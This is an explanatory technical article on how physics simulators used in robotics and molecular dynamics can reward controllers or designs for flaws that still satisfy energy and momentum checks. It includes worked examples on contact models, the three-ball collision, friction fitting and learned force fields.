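# Simulator exploits that satisfy every conservation law

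## Simulators, optimizers and what an invariant check tests

A consistent exploit is a robot controller or machine design that scores well in a physics simulation because of an error in the simulator, even though the simulated motion obeys every conservation law. The advantage disappears on the real machine. The problem arises because simulation is cheap and safe, so researchers let a computer search through thousands of candidate controllers there and put only the winner on hardware.

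In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, for example, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) used an evolutionary algorithm to find a gait for a small four-legged robot with eight motors. The score was the distance the robot covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best gaits covered 1294 mm on average in simulation. On the real robot, the same gaits averaged 411 mm, with a standard deviation of 425 mm. The researchers attribute much of the loss to slippage, which the simulator's contact model could not reproduce finely enough. They report no energy or momentum check on these gaits, so some may also have broken a conservation law, but a slippage error does not have to break one. A simulated foot that grips where a real foot would skid still pushes on the floor as hard as the floor pushes back, and the motors still supply the energy for all of the motion.

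Roboticists call this difference between behaviour in simulation and behaviour on the real system the reality gap.

### How a simulator advances one step

A simulator is a program that computes a physical system's next state from its current state, the applied actions and a set of parameters. Most robot simulators treat the robot and its surroundings as rigid bodies. The state then consists of a list of positions and joint angles, q, and a list of velocities, v. The parameters include masses, dimensions, friction coefficients and motor constants. Time advances in steps of length Δt, usually a few milliseconds.

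Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, set out the physics behind such a step. The simulator first adds up the forces. A motor model turns the controller's command into joint torques τ, and a term b collects gravity and the centrifugal and Coriolis effects of moving linkages. If nothing touched anything, the velocity at the end of the step would be v_f, where

M v_f = M v + (τ − b) Δt

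and M is the inertia matrix, which plays the part of mass for a system with many joints.

Next comes contact. A collision detector measures the distance between nearby bodies and gives it a negative sign if they overlap. For every contact, a contact solver then looks for an impulse λ (a force multiplied by the time it acts) that corrects the velocity:

M v_new = M v_f + Jᵀλ

The matrix J converts joint velocities into velocities at the contact points, and its transpose Jᵀ converts each contact impulse into impulses at the joints. The part of the impulse λ that points out of the surface must be zero or positive, the surfaces must not move further into each other, and the impulse must be zero once they separate. Friction acts along the surface and can be at most μ times the outward part, where μ is the friction coefficient. If the contact slides, friction opposes the sliding. The coefficient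 of restitution sets how much speed remains after a bounce. Engines relax these conditions in different ways to save computing time, and Le Lidec and colleagues found that some common shortcuts can severely widen the reality gap.

Finally, the integrator updates the positions using q_new = q + v_new Δt. Because time advances in discrete steps, bodies can overlap slightly before the detector registers a contact. Simulators commonly correct this by adding a separating velocity proportional to the depth of the overlap.

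### How an optimizer uses the score

A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the system observes. An optimizer is any procedure that searches for the policy or design with the best simulated score. The optimizer proposes a candidate, the simulator runs it for hundreds or thousands of steps, and the optimizer uses the score to choose the next candidates.

The score can be very simple. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, trained a neural network to make a four-legged robot called Minitaur run. At each step the reward was the distance gained in the running direction, minus 0.008 times the energy the motors spent. An episode ended after 1000 steps, or earlier if the body tilted by more than 0.5 radians. The distance and energy both come from the simulator, so if the simulated motors are stronger than the real ones, the policy is fully rewarded for the extra speed,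 and the search favours policies that depend on it.

### What an invariant check tests

An invariant check is a test that a simulated trajectory balances energy and momentum and respects the constraints on solid bodies. It needs only quantities that the simulator already holds: positions, velocities, forces and contacts. There are four main conditions:

- Over any interval, the total momentum of the system changes by exactly the impulse that gravity and outside bodies deliver. The same holds for angular momentum and the twisting impulses.
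- Energy balances: ΔK + ΔU = W − Q. Here K is kinetic energy, U is energy stored in height and in springs, W is the work that motors and other outside forces do, and Q is the heat from friction, impacts and damping.
- Solid bodies do not overlap, so the signed distance between them never falls below zero by more than a small tolerance.
- Contacts push but never pull, so the outward part of each contact impulse is never negative.

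A sliding box illustrates how to account for momentum and energy. Suppose a 1 kg box slides across a floor at 2 m/s with a friction coefficient of 0.5. Over one 4 ms step, friction delivers an impulse of 0.0196 N·s, which slows the box to 1.980 m/s, and the floor receives an equal impulse in the opposite direction. The box loses 0.0390 J of kinetic energy. The heat generated, calculated as the friction force times the distance the integrator moves the box, is 0.0389 J. These energies differ by half a percent because the step has a finite length, so every practical check needs a tolerance.

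*PhysCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated three-dimensional scenes, uses typical tolerances. In a collision, total momentum may change by at most 5% of its initial size. An elastic collision must keep at least 95% of its kinetic energy, and an inelastic one must lose an amount within a range specified for that scene. For a body sliding down a slope of angle θ, the acceleration must be within 5% of g(sin θ − μ cos θ). The friction coefficient μ comes from the scene's own label, so the check does not detect an unrealistic label.

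If the person running the check computes the heat Q separately, from friction forces and sliding distances, the energy balance is a real test. If Q is defined as whatever energy is missing, the balance always closes, and the check can only test that Q is not negative. Many checks take this weaker form. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (2026), which examines computer-generated vehicle collisions, applies a penalty only when kinetic energy rises during the impact, so a crash that dissipates far too much energy gets no penalty. Its momentum tests are also approximate, because they assume that the forces between the vehicles are much larger than any outside force during the impact.

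### An error that breaks the energy balance

Checks of this kind do find serious faults. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SimuGuard, an auditing tool that records the state of a simulated robot test at every physics step. In one episode, a policy called LingBot-VA places a can in a basket and lets go. The can's speed then jumps from 0.2 to 22 m/s in a single 4 ms step, although no part of the robot is touching it. The can flies out and the benchmark records a failure.

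The can weighs 10 g, so it has gained 2.4 J with no physical source. It would have to fall about 25 metres to reach that speed. The simulation would immediately fail an energy check but might well pass a momentum check, because a contact solver applies equal and opposite impulses to the two bodies it separates.

Zhou and colleagues traced the jump to a false contact. The physics engine, PhysX, uses a fixed threshold to discard triangles that are too small to handle reliably, and small pieces of a thin basket wall fall below it. The collision detector then returns an overlap where the can and the wall do not touch. The median false overlap was 21.5 mm across 99 such events on this task. The engine removes the whole overlap in one 4 ms step, so an overlap of 21.5 mm produces a speed of 5.4 m/s.

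SimuGuard's detection rule has three stages. The first stage selects sudden motion that begins at a contact. An object becomes a candidate if its velocity changes by 0.35 m/s or more in a single 4 ms step, its speed is above 0.5 m/s, and it was in contact with another body no more than 40 ms earlier. Within the next 240 ms it must also travel at least 4 cm, and either fly free for 16 ms or stay in violent contact with its container. The second stage removes falls by keeping an event only if the object's peak speed exceeds 1.5 times √(2gΔz), the speed gravity alone would give it over the height Δz it dropped. The third stage removes objects the robot moves indirectly, such as bread in a basket that the robot shoves. It discards the event if the object's peak speed is less than 1.5 times that of the fastest body linking it to the robot.

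All three stages compare speeds and none computes the work done on the object, so SimuGuard is only a proxy for an energy balance and would miss an object that gained energy slowly. It also raises false alarms. Robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged events in clips from the can task physically implausible, but on two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, fewer than a third of the flags that people checked were correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat human review as the final standard.

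The repair lowered the threshold. In 100 new episodes on five tasks that involve containers, LingBot-VA succeeded 98 times with the repaired engine and 89 times with the released one, and the number of episodes with an ejection fell from 12 to zero. On 39 other tasks the success rate barely changed, with 719 successes out of 780 after the repair and 721 before it.

The same audit found violations of the other constraints. In LIBERO, another robot benchmark, 650 of 2000 stored starting states had objects inside the floor or the table, up to 37.7 mm deep. In RoboLab, some objects stuck to a gripper after it opened, including a drill that hung from one finger, which looks very much like a contact that pulls.

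The flying can make the policy fail, so it is a simulator error but not an exploit. Optimizers also find errors that raise their score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes simulated creatures that evolved to exploit a crude integrator's errors. After the researchers fixed such errors, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that broke no physical law.

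### Errors that the checks let through

A simulated motion can satisfy every conservation law and still be wrong, because those laws do not determine a floor's friction or a motor's strength. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) surveys the sources of the gap between simulation and reality, three of which matter most here.

A parameter error is a wrong number in an equation of the right form, such as a friction coefficient of 0.8 for a floor where the true value is 0.5. An idealization is a deliberate simplification in the form of the equations. For example, most simulators treat robot links as perfectly rigid, although real links bend and vibrate under load. An omitted effect is a physical process with no term in the model. In the standard simulator that Tan and colleagues started from, for example, motor commands and sensor readings had no delay. Policies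 that were stable there often oscillated and failed on the robot.

Idealization and omission can overlap. A motor model in which torque grows in proportion to current without limit both simplifies the motor and leaves out its saturation.

Aljalbout and colleagues also list numerical integration as a source of the gap. This is a different sort of fault, because the equations may be right even if the computer solves them poorly. To engineers, verification means checking that the program solves its equations correctly, and it includes invariant checks. Validation means checking that the equations and the numbers in them are right for the purpose at hand.

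Usage varies, and a test's label does not always show which kind of test it is. *Kamino* (Tsounis, Maloisel and colleagues, 2026) presents a new rigid-body solver and tests it under the heading of physics validation. The tests simulate a sliding box, a bouncing ball, a stack of boxes with very different masses and a four-bar linkage, and compare the results with exact solutions. They also measure how far the solver's output strays from its own joint and contact conditions. These careful tests exposed defects in rival solvers, including bodies that sink into the ground under heavy loads and linkages that gain energy. In the terms above they are verification, because they compare the solver with the mathematics of ideal rigid bodies, not with measurements of real objects.

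Validating a simulator requires real-world measurements. In *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a motion-capture system accurate to a millimetre to record about 1,560 trials across 22 families of experiments, from cubes sliding down slopes to cloth pulled out from under objects. They measured the friction and bounce of the rigid objects and the stiffness of the soft ones, and gave those values to three simulators (Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton). They then started each simulation from the recorded initial state and compared the simulated and recorded motion for 14 of the families. None of the three simulators was accurate throughout. The largest discrepancies were in sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and the deformation of solid foam and rubber.

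Fidelity is how closely a simulator's predictions match measurements of the real system. Any claim about fidelity therefore has to include the conditions and quantities it covers. A simulator that predicts a sliding cube's motion well may still be badly wrong about a bouncing ball, and a policy that bounces will depend on predictions nobody has checked against measurements.

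## Why conservation laws do not fix the outcome

Momentum and energy are totals for a whole system. A simulator has to predict how those totals divide among the parts of a machine, and many different divisions add up to the same totals. The argument that a wrong motion can pass every invariant check has four steps:

1. An invariant check uses only the simulated trajectory and the model's own formulas for energy, momentum and contact.
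2. Whole families of models pass it. The members of a family differ in a number, such as a stiffness or a friction coefficient, or in the rule for resolving collisions.
3. Members of the same family predict different outcomes from the same starting state.
4. The real system produces one outcome. Since every member passes, a pass cannot show which member predicts it.

A short calculation explains why whole families pass. Suppose a body of mass m moves along a line under a force F that equals minus the slope of some potential energy U(x). Its total energy is E = ½mv² + U(x), and this changes at the rate

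dE/dt = v(m dv/dt + dU/dx) = v(F − F) = 0

The energy balance doesn't depend on the shape of U, so it closes as well for a spring ten times too stiff as for one with the right stiffness. Momentum is also conserved whenever two bodies push on each other equally, however hard they push. An energy check can show that the simulator took its forces and energies from the same U and that the integrator followed those forces closely, but not that U describes the real machine.

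### Three balls in a line

The smallest example needs three balls of equal mass on a frictionless line. Balls 2 and 3 are at rest and touching, and ball 1 strikes ball 2 at speed 1. If the collision loses no energy, the velocities afterwards satisfy

u₁ + u₂ + u₃ = 1

u₁² + u₂² + u₃² = 1

There are three unknowns and only two equations. *Concurrent multiple impacts modelling* (Acary and Brogliato, 2003) gives two solutions. In the textbook solution, (0, 0, 1), balls 1 and 2 end at rest and ball 3 leaves with all the speed. In the other, (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), ball 1 bounces back and the other two move off together. The second solution also has a total momentum of 1, and its squared velocities, 1/9 + 4/9 + 4/9, add up to 1.

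These are the ends of a continuous range. The momentum equation describes a plane and the energy equation a sphere, and the two meet in a circle. The balls cannot pass through each other, so ball 1 must end up no faster than ball 2, and ball 2 no faster than ball 3. Three speeds can fall in six different orders, which divide the circle into six equal arcs, and only one of these arcs has the balls in the permitted order. Acary and Brogliato label the points on it by α, the impulse between balls 1 and 2 divided by the impulse between balls 2 and 3:

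u₁ = (1 − α)/D, u₂ = α(α − 1)/D, u₃ = α/D, where D = 1 − α + α²

The textbook outcome has α = 1 and the other has α = 2. The conservation laws also allow every value in between. For example, α = 1.5 gives (−2/7, 3/7, 6/7), which would also pass an invariant check.

Acary and Brogliato replaced the rigid contacts with springs and found that α depends on the relative stiffness of the two contacts but not on their absolute stiffness. If the contact between balls 2 and 3 is much stiffer than the other, those two balls respond almost as one body and the outcome approaches (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). If it is much softer, the collision between balls 1 and 2 ends before much force reaches ball 3, and the outcome approaches (0, 0, 1). Two equal linear springs give about (−0.13, 0.15, 0.98). Making both contacts a thousand times stiffer brings the model closer to rigid but does not change the outcome. A fully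 rigid model contains no stiffnesses, so it lacks the information that determines the outcome, and its programmer has to supply a rule instead.

Common solvers use different rules. *Reflections on Simultaneous Impact*, by Smith, Kaufman and colleagues, compares two popular types. One computes all the contact impulses together, as a linear complementarity problem, and reverses the closing speed at each contact. Balls 2 and 3 have no closing speed, so they stay together, and the final velocities are (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). The other resolves the contacts one pair at a time and gives (0, 0, 1). If an optimizer scored designs by the speed of ball 3, the same design would score 50% higher with the second solver than with the first, even though both simulations would conserve momentum and energy exactly.

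Solvers can also get this collision wrong in ways that an energy check catches. Seghete and Murphey (2017), in *A propagative model of simultaneous impact*, simulated it in the Bullet physics engine with perfectly elastic spheres. At some impact speeds the system gained as much as 30% in energy, and the error stayed the same when they varied the step rate from 60 to 6,000 steps per second. At other speeds Bullet conserved energy, so those runs would have passed an energy check, but the result was still far from the experimental one.

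Conservation laws leave more undetermined in a longer chain. Hutzler, Delaney and colleagues (2004) note in *Rocking Newton's cradle* that a chain of N balls has N velocities but only two conservation equations, so the five-ball desk toy has three degrees of freedom left over. In a real cradle, contrary to the textbook account, the first impact breaks up the line and sets every ball moving. In an earlier simulation that Hutzler and colleagues describe, ball 5 left with nearly all of the momentum, ball 4 carried about 12% of it, and the first three balls recoiled.

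Hutzler and colleagues used an energy check only to choose the time step for their simulation. With the step they chose, the energy error stayed within 0.005% over more than 10,000 swings. Their evidence that the model was right came from comparing it with a real cradle. *Granular physics in low-gravity environments using DEM* (2011) reports even smaller errors for a simulated four-ball cradle, which conserved momentum to about one part in 10¹² and kinetic energy to one part in 10¹¹. Such figures show that the program solved its contact equations accurately, but a simulated cradle with the wrong stiffness could conserve momentum and energy equally well.

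### One contact and the energy ellipse

Smith and colleagues point out that simultaneous contacts, like the two in the three-ball collision, are typical in simulation, partly because solvers that advance in fixed steps treat all the collisions within a step as simultaneous. Conservation laws also don't determine the outcome of a single contact if the impact can lose energy or involve friction.

Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models*, analyse a flat object that moves in a vertical plane and hits a fixed surface. Its velocity v has three components: sideways, vertical and spin. The impulse P from the surface has two, one along the surface and one out of it. Momentum balance takes the same form as in the simulator step:

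M(v_after − v_before) = JᵀP

This gives three equations in five unknowns, the three final velocities and the two impulse components. (Fazeli and colleagues write "six unknowns", but the dimensions they state give five.) Any impulse satisfies the equations, because the final velocity adjusts to match.

Energy narrows the choice. Let c = Jv be the velocity of the contact point, and let M_c be the effective mass at that point, defined by M_c⁻¹ = JM⁻¹Jᵀ. The impact then changes the kinetic energy by

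ΔK = cᵀP + ½PᵀM_c⁻¹P

where c is the value just before the impact. The surface supplies no energy, so ΔK cannot be positive. Completing the square turns this condition into

(P + M_c c)ᵀ M_c⁻¹ (P + M_c c) ≤ cᵀM_c c

On a graph of the two impulse components, the impulses that add no energy form a filled ellipse, which Fazeli and colleagues call the energy ellipse. Impulses on its rim lose no energy. The impulse at its centre loses the most because it stops the contact point. The condition that the surfaces must not move further into each other removes the half of the ellipse on one side of a line through the centre. The rule that contacts never pull can remove part of the other half. Every impulse in the region that remains passes the check.

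Numbers make the size of this region easier to judge. Suppose a uniform 1 kg disc hits the floor on its rim without spinning, moving at 3 m/s sideways and 2 m/s downwards. If P_t is the impulse along the floor and P_n the impulse out of it, the conditions become

1.5(P_t + 1)² + 0.5(P_n − 2)² ≤ 3.5 and P_n ≥ 2

Four contact laws that satisfy both conditions predict very different motions:

| Contact law | P_t, P_n (N·s) | Sideways speed (m/s) | Upward speed (m/s) | Rim speed from spin (m/s) | Kinetic energy lost (J) |
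|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No friction, perfect bounce | 0, 4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Friction 0.1, restitution 0.5 | −0.3, 3 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.27 |
| Friction 0.3, restitution 0.5 | −0.9, 3 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.99 |
| Surface grips and springs back | −2, 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The frictionless disc and the disc that grips and springs back both keep all their kinetic energy, but the frictionless one leaves with three times the sideways speed. The two middle rows of the table differ only in the friction coefficient. Calculating the frictional heat separately would not expose a wrong coefficient, because the calculation would use the simulator's own friction force.

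Fazeli and colleagues examined six common rigid-contact models and compared them with measurements of dropped objects. Each model has two adjustable numbers, friction and restitution, and covers only part of the permitted region. No conservation law forbids a reversal of the contact point's sliding direction, as in the last row of the table, but none of the six models allows it.

Conservation laws leave more of the outcome undetermined as the number of contacts grows. When a four-legged robot lands on all its feet at once, the floor's impulses have twelve unknown components, three per foot. The momentum equations give the velocities that result from any set of impulses, but they do not determine the impulses themselves. Even an exactly known energy loss would add only one equation.

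### Simulated energy and true energy

Molecular dynamics programs move atoms under computed forces. Practitioners routinely check whether these simulations conserve energy, and many take the result as evidence of quality. *Implementation and Validation of an OpenMM Plugin for the Deep Potential Representation*, for instance, describes energy conservation as an important test for confirming that simulation results are reliable.

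Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-conserving molecular dynamics is not energy conserving*, object that such a test looks at the wrong energy. They distinguish the energy that the simulation assigns to the atoms from the true energy of the same motion. With K for kinetic energy and x for the positions, the difference comes down to which potential energy enters the sum:

E_sim = K + U_model(x)

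E_true = K + U_real(x)

If the program solves its equations exactly, E_sim stays constant, but E_true changes at the rate (F_model − F_real)·v, the rate at which the error in the force does work.

A simulator can keep its own calculated energy constant while the true energy of the same motion changes. Suppose a spring has a real stiffness of 100 N/m, the model uses 64 N/m, and the simulation releases a 1 kg mass 0.1 m from its resting point. The simulated energy stays at 0.32 J. Calculated with the real stiffness, the energy of that motion varies between 0.32 J in the middle and 0.50 J at each end. The simulated mass also oscillates 20% too slowly.

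Machine-learned models of atomic forces have made the problem more pressing. Zhang and colleagues observe that molecules simulated with these models often fall apart when they should not, so monitoring the simulated energy has little value. They propose estimating how far a simulation departs from constant true energy and demonstrate the method on simulated infrared spectra.

A simulation could keep the true energy constant and still be wrong. A force error at right angles to the motion does no work, so it bends the path without changing the energy. After the three-ball collision, when all the energy is kinetic, every outcome on the arc has the correct true energy.

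So far the fault has been in the model. Errors in the numerical solution can escape an energy check too, because some popular integrators protect the energy far better than they protect anything else. Consider again a mass on a spring, with natural frequency ω, and a program that updates the velocity first and the position second, as in the simulator step described earlier. At every step this method exactly conserves the quantity

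v² + ω²x² − ω²Δt·xv

The first two terms are proportional to the ordinary energy. The extra term makes the energy rise and fall a little during each swing, but these changes cannot build up into a long-term drift. The timing is still wrong. With a long step of Δt = 1/ω, the simulated motion repeats exactly every 6 steps, while the real motion repeats every 2π (about 6.28) steps. After eleven swings, the simulated mass is on the opposite side from the real one. Shorter steps reduce the timing error but do not remove it.

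Toxvaerd (2026) argues in *How to calculate temperature and energy in Molecular Dynamics* that the usual formula for velocity in molecular dynamics programs is incorrect, and that with the correct one the step-by-step motion conserves energy exactly. If so, constant energy is a property of the algorithm and holds for any conservative forces the user supplies.

Two faults can also mask each other. Protein simulations often hold certain bond lengths fixed to within a tolerance. A loose tolerance can drain energy from the system, while a time step that is too long adds energy. A run with both faults can therefore show less energy drift than a run with only one, and so appear more accurate.

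A program can impose conservation directly. *FlashMD* (2025) presents a machine-learned model that predicts molecular motion over long time steps. Without correction, the simulated system's total energy drifts fast enough to make runs unstable. A correction that holds the energy exactly constant makes the runs stable, but it does not guarantee that the simulation visits molecular states as often as it should. When a program enforces conservation this way, checking that energy is conserved gives the user almost no information.

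The energy test is still useful for the narrower task of verifying software. *Convolutional Kernel-Embedded E(3)-Equivariant Networks (KEN)* uses it to confirm that the software computes forces as the exact gradient of its own energy function. The test repeats constant-energy runs with three time steps and three sets of random starting velocities, so that the result does not depend on one lucky start.

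### Adding stricter conditions

The second law of thermodynamics rules out some outcomes but does not determine which of the rest occurs. It forbids an impact from creating kinetic energy, and this confined the disc's impulses to an ellipse. It also eliminates some collision rules. *Two Dimensional Rigid Body Collisions with Friction* shows that certain methods for rigid impacts increase the system's energy, and recommends Poisson's definition of restitution, which compares impulses, over Newton's, which compares speeds. But the second law requires only that the energy lost not be negative. Every outcome on the three-ball arc loses exactly zero energy, so the law excludes none of them.

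Selecting a single outcome requires conditions beyond conservation. In *Nonexpansivity of the Newton's Cradle Impact Law*, Leine and Winandy (2015) require that a collision law for three balls never let them overlap, pull on each other or gain energy. An invariant check tests these same conditions, and every outcome on the arc satisfies them. To obtain a single law, Leine and Winandy also required that small changes in the incoming velocities cause only small changes in the outcome, and that the law be able to produce every permitted combination of separating speeds. With energy conserved, these added requirements select the textbook outcome. They are reasonable, but they are choices about the form of the law, and other choices would select a different outcome.

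Smith and colleagues add two conditions: touching bodies must be able to break apart, and a symmetrical collision must have a symmetrical result. When a box falls flat onto a floor, a solver that handles its corners one at a time can send it spinning off at an angle. This motion violates the symmetry condition but meets all the others. The algorithm that Smith and colleagues propose meets every condition and gives (0, 0, 1) for three balls in a row, while two equal springs give (−0.13, 0.15, 0.98). Extra conditions like these need no measurements and can rule out many models, but they cannot supply a stiffness ratio that the model does not contain.

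Measuring energy on the real machine is more promising. An engineer could record how much energy a robot's motors draw and compare the total with the simulation. A mismatch would reveal, for example, a simulated motor that is too efficient. But this is validation rather than an invariant check, and the choice of quantity still matters. Measuring the total energy after a three-ball collision would not distinguish one outcome from another, but measuring the speed of ball 3 would.

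### When the balance fails

Many uses still require a simulator to pass invariant checks, although passing them is never sufficient. Machine-learned force models show why the checks are necessary.

The standard approach is to train a model to predict energy and then differentiate the result to get the forces. Some newer models predict the forces directly, which is faster, and rely on their training data to make those forces approximately conservative. The danger is that a small error can do work on every lap of a closed path. Take the force

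F = (−kx − cy, −ky + cx)

The terms in k describe an ordinary spring, and the terms in c are the error. A particle that goes once around a circle of radius r, in the direction of the extra force, gains 2πcr² of energy. If c is 1% of k, the force is wrong by only 1% at each point, yet the energy of a circling particle grows by about 6% on the first lap. In a robot simulator with a defect like this, an optimizer could power the robot with energy that has no physical source.

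In *The dark side of the forces*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025, Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024) tested such models in practice. They found instability in several types of molecular dynamics and trouble in geometry optimization, the search for the arrangement of atoms with the lowest energy. If the forces do not derive from any energy, the search has no well-defined stopping point. They conclude that energy conservation, unlike rotational symmetry, is hard for a model to learn and hard to monitor and correct. They suggest pairing a fast direct model with a conservative one, which keeps much of the speed without these problems.

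Whether a model conserves energy can depend on the size of the system. *How simple can you go?* (2025) reports that MD-ET, a direct force model, roughly conserved energy for some small molecular systems. In larger ones, the total energy tended to rise, and the extra energy shook the structure until the simulation became unstable. Testing the model only on one of those small systems would have missed this problem.

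Many simulations use a thermostat, an algorithm that adds or removes energy to hold the temperature steady. The thermostat can hide an energy leak, but *Implicit Machine Learning Force Fields Accelerate Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2026) reports that the correction makes the simulation less efficient at exploring the molecule's possible states. How much conservation matters therefore depends on the task. *Orb-v3* (2025), which introduces a family of atomic models, notes that most predictions of experimental quantities come from runs at constant temperature or pressure, while some kinds of work need constant energy. Only one of the Orb-v3 models rigorously meets that stricter requirement.

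Better conservation does not always mean better accuracy. When a charged particle follows an elongated orbit around a fixed charge, a fixed-step integrator can keep the energy nearly constant while the orbit slowly rotates away from its correct orientation. An integrator that takes shorter steps near the fixed charge can follow the true orbit much more closely with the same number of steps, even if the energy drifts more over a long run.

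## Wrong friction coefficients and other wrong parameters

Friction is a good place to start with parameter errors, because in most robot simulators one coefficient sets how strongly two surfaces resist sliding.

These simulators use Coulomb's model of dry friction. Let N be the force pressing two surfaces together and μ the friction coefficient. While the surfaces stick, friction takes whatever value is needed to prevent sliding, up to μN. Once they slide, friction equals μN and opposes the motion. The model is rough and empirical, but it has only one parameter. *Inverse Dynamics with Rigid Contact and Friction* (2015) contrasts it with the more detailed LuGre model, whose seven parameters are tedious to fit.

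When a body of mass m slides a distance s across a level floor with friction coefficient μ, it loses kinetic energy μmgs and the contact generates the same amount of heat. This holds for any μ, so energy balances even when the coefficient is wrong.

### The sliding puck

Suppose a launcher slides a 1 kg puck across a level floor, and an optimizer searches for the fastest launch that still stops within 1 m. A puck launched at speed v stops after a distance

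d = v²/(2μg)

The simulator has a friction coefficient of 0.3, so the optimizer chooses a speed of 2.43 m/s. The real floor's coefficient is 0.2, so the puck slides 1.5 m on it.

| | Simulation | Real floor |
|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Launch speed (m/s) | 2.43 | 2.43 |
| Time to stop (s) | 0.82 | 1.24 |
| Stopping distance (m) | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Kinetic energy lost (J) | 2.94 | 2.94 |
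| Heat from friction (J) | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Momentum lost (N·s) | 2.43 | 2.43 |
| Impulse from friction (N·s) | 2.43 | 2.43 |

Energy and momentum balance both in the simulator and on the real floor, where a weaker friction force removes the same amount of each by acting over a longer distance and a longer time.

In reality, the fastest launch that stops within 1 m is 1.98 m/s. The optimizer's launch is 0.45 m/s faster, an advantage that exists only in the simulator, which makes this launch a consistent exploit. The simulator underestimates the stopping distance by the same proportion at every speed, but a slower launch can still meet the limit. At 1.5 m/s, for example, the puck would slide 0.57 m instead of the predicted 0.38 m. The optimizer's launch exceeds the limit because its predicted stopping distance was already the full metre.

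Errors in mass, inertia and damping work the same way. A motor that pushes a cart with a force of 10 N over 1 m does 10 J of work. A simulated 1 kg cart reaches 4.47 m/s, while a real 1.25 kg cart reaches 4.00 m/s. Both have 10 J of kinetic energy. For a rotating link, torque times angle replaces force times distance, and moment of inertia replaces mass. With a damping force of c times the speed, a coasting body travels mv/c before it stops. Halving c doubles that distance, but the total heat is ½mv² for every value of c.

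### Fitting three engines to the same cube

The obvious remedy for a wrong friction coefficient is to measure the real one. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) compared a measured coefficient with the values that made simulations match real motion. Its main data were 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. A tilt test, in which the experimenter tilts the surface until the object slides, gave a friction coefficient of 0.18. The coefficient is the tangent of the angle at which sliding starts, here about 10 degrees.

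They simulated the tosses in three engines that handle contact differently:

- Drake lets bodies overlap slightly and pushes them apart with a nonlinear spring and damper. It uses a smoothed version of Coulomb's law.
- MuJoCo softens rigid contact so that each step becomes an optimization problem with a unique solution.
- Bullet treats contact as rigid and corrects the contacts one at a time. It may stop before the answer has converged, and it relies on a spring-damper correction to limit overlap.

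For each engine, Acosta and colleagues used a search algorithm to fit the friction, stiffness and damping of the contact, minimizing the average error across tosses. Each simulated toss started from the recorded initial state, and its error combined the squared differences between simulated and recorded position and orientation over the whole toss.

| Engine | Best-fitting friction | Position error (% of cube width) | Rotation error (degrees) |
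|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 0.10 | 13.5 | 16.5 |
| MuJoCo | 0.22 | 25.1 | 21.7 |
| Bullet | 0.36 | 14.9 | 16.5 |

(The original journal version lists wrong Bullet parameters because of a transcription error, which Acosta and colleagues later corrected.)

Drake, Bullet and MuJoCo all reproduced the cube's general motion well. The rotation errors had standard deviations of about 20 degrees across tosses, partly because the simulated cube sometimes slid where the real one bounced, and the simulated cube then settled on a different face. The cube bounced too little in Drake and Bullet. It bounced more in MuJoCo, but the impacts were too soft and lasted too long.

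The second data set consisted of 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. Acosta and colleagues simulated a 50 ms window around each landing and applied the motor torques measured on the robot. They left out Bullet, which did not natively support the extra inertia of Cassie's motors and gearboxes. Drake and MuJoCo both captured the main motion of the landing, with best-fitting friction coefficients of 0.45 and 0.43.

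Acosta and colleagues suggest that extensive fitting is unnecessary, because a wide range of contact parameters gave accurate results. That is reasonable for landings like these, but not for every task. The cube results were sensitive to friction in all three engines, and the puck's friction coefficient directly sets the highest speed the optimizer can choose.

### What a fitted coefficient describes

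The values 0.10, 0.22 and 0.36 cannot all be the friction coefficient of acrylic on wood. A tilt test usually measures friction at the moment sliding begins, which can differ from friction during fast sliding. That might explain why the tosses gave a different value from the tilt test, but not why the same tosses gave three values. Acosta and colleagues suggest that each engine needs its own coefficient to make up for effects its contact model leaves out.

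Fazeli and colleagues fitted six rigid-contact models to drops of plastic objects onto an aluminium plate. The fitted friction coefficients ranged from 0.06 to 0.12, although a test on a slope had given 0.3. Using 0.3 in the models made their predictions significantly worse. When they fitted each drop separately, the coefficient varied widely even within one model. They conclude that the fitted values lose their physical meaning because they compensate for deformation, vibration and other unmodelled effects.

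A fitted coefficient therefore depends on the model as well as the material, and there may be no single correct value to enter. Changing MuJoCo's coefficient from the fitted 0.22 to the measured 0.18, without refitting the other parameters, would make its predictions of the tosses worse on average. For similar tosses 0.22 is the better choice, but it may not suit a slow slide or a different engine.

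Fitting a parameter can even hide the absence of an entire process. In *Simulating Robotic Locomotion in Sand*, Brown, Treers and Daltorio (2026) added a model of sand to MuJoCo and compared it with three versions of the engine's own contact model, using a six-legged robot whose feet sink into the ground as it walks. In one version, they kept the ground rigid and lowered its friction until the simulated walking speed was close to the real one. A coefficient of 0.008, far below what a tilt test on sand would give, brought the speed within 5% on average across several payloads. The low friction imitated the slipping that sand causes, but the simulated feet could not sink, so the body height was wrong. Extra payload also made the simulated robot slightly faster, while too much weight slowed the real one. An optimizer that used the low-friction model to choose a payload could pick one that is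 too heavy.

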